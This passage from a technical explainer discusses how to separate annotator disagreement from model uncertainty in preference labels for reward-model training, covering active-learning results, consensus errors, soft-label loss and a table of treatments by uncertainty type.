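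They then compared the average aleatoric estimate for each emotion with how often annotators disagreed about it. The rank correlation was 0.489, against 0.290 for an ordinary ensemble of five output layers. The estimate evidently partly reflects human disagreement, but the comparison covered only 23 emotions, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.78, and the correlation fell to 0.336 on the test set. The comparison also did not test whether the method can identify the ambiguous comments within one emotion, which is closer to what weighting individual pairs requires.

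The same method had a higher correlation, 0.556, when the researchers trained it on majority labels alone, so the improvement did not come from training on the annotators' full distribution. The researchers still needed the extra votes to check the estimate.

The epistemic estimate did badly when Inoshita and Ueno used it to choose which comments to label. They selected 500 comments in each of 20 rounds. Choosing by expected information gain gave final accuracies of 8%, 20% and 30% in three runs, compared with about 45% for random choice and 46% for choosing by total entropy. They attribute the low accuracies to the method's focus on rare emotions and the lack of a rule to keep each batch varied.

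Melo and colleagues found the opposite for preference pairs, where epistemic uncertainty worked much better than total uncertainty once their method also favored varied prompts. Swapping the two responses reverses the label, so preference labels have no rare classes and that part of the problem should not carry over. Rare topics could still cause a similar problem if a developer labelled or up-weighted only the pairs with the most disagreement.

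### When annotators agree on the wrong answer

Repeated labels measure what a group of annotators prefers, not which response is correct. Suppose 90% of laypeople choose the wrong answer, that apixaban is safe, because it sounds more confident. Two of their labels would agree 82% of the time. With enough such labels, a model would learn to predict the 90% accurately, V would fall to zero, and both kinds of uncertainty would appear low. Adding more laypeople would make the wrong answer look more certain, whereas a cardiologist's label could reveal the error. On technical questions, the second annotator's expertise therefore matters more than the number of labels.

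### Matching the treatment to the uncertainty

For a pair with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, a soft label is better than a low weight. A soft label q is the estimated share of people who prefer the first response, and the loss becomes

L = −[ q log σ(m) + (1 − q) log σ(−m) ]

where m is the first response's score minus the second's. This loss is lowest when σ(m) equals q. For the poems q is one half, so training pulls the margin towards 0. A weight of 0 would leave the model free to prefer either poem strongly. If the developer has kept every annotator's vote, training on all the votes at equal weight has the same effect as a soft label, apart from the overall scale, so discarding the minority's votes creates part of the problem that weights are meant to solve.

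When both kinds of uncertainty seem high, the first step is to gather more information. The two can't both be very high, because a yes/no label has at most 0.693 nats of uncertainty in total. For instance, predictions of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.556 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.138 of epistemic. But models that disagree about which response wins are unlikely to estimate label noise well, so the 0.556 is little more than a guess. AERO, which filters separately for disagreement and ambiguity, would send a prompt for labelling because the models disagree and could then drop the pair because it is ambiguous.

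Mislabelled pairs need a separate check, because the estimates of annotator noise and reward-model uncertainty can both be low when the recorded label is wrong. If the models confidently contradict a label, the developer should ask a second annotator before reducing the pair's weight, since the models may all be making the same mistake. The treatments below assume that the label has passed this check.

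| Aleatoric | Epistemic | Treatment | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Full weight | The models agree on a clear preference, and the label matches it | Models and annotators may share the same bias |
| High | Low | Soft label | People are split, and the soft label records the split | Barely trained models can produce a false tie, and annotators may have missed a difference that an expert would see |
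| Low | High | Another label, with the existing one at full weight | The label is informative, and few similar pairs could correct it if it is wrong | Until the second label arrives, a single mistake can have a large effect |
| High | High | Relabel before weighting | The models know too little to estimate the noise | A near-tie can take dozens of labels to identify |
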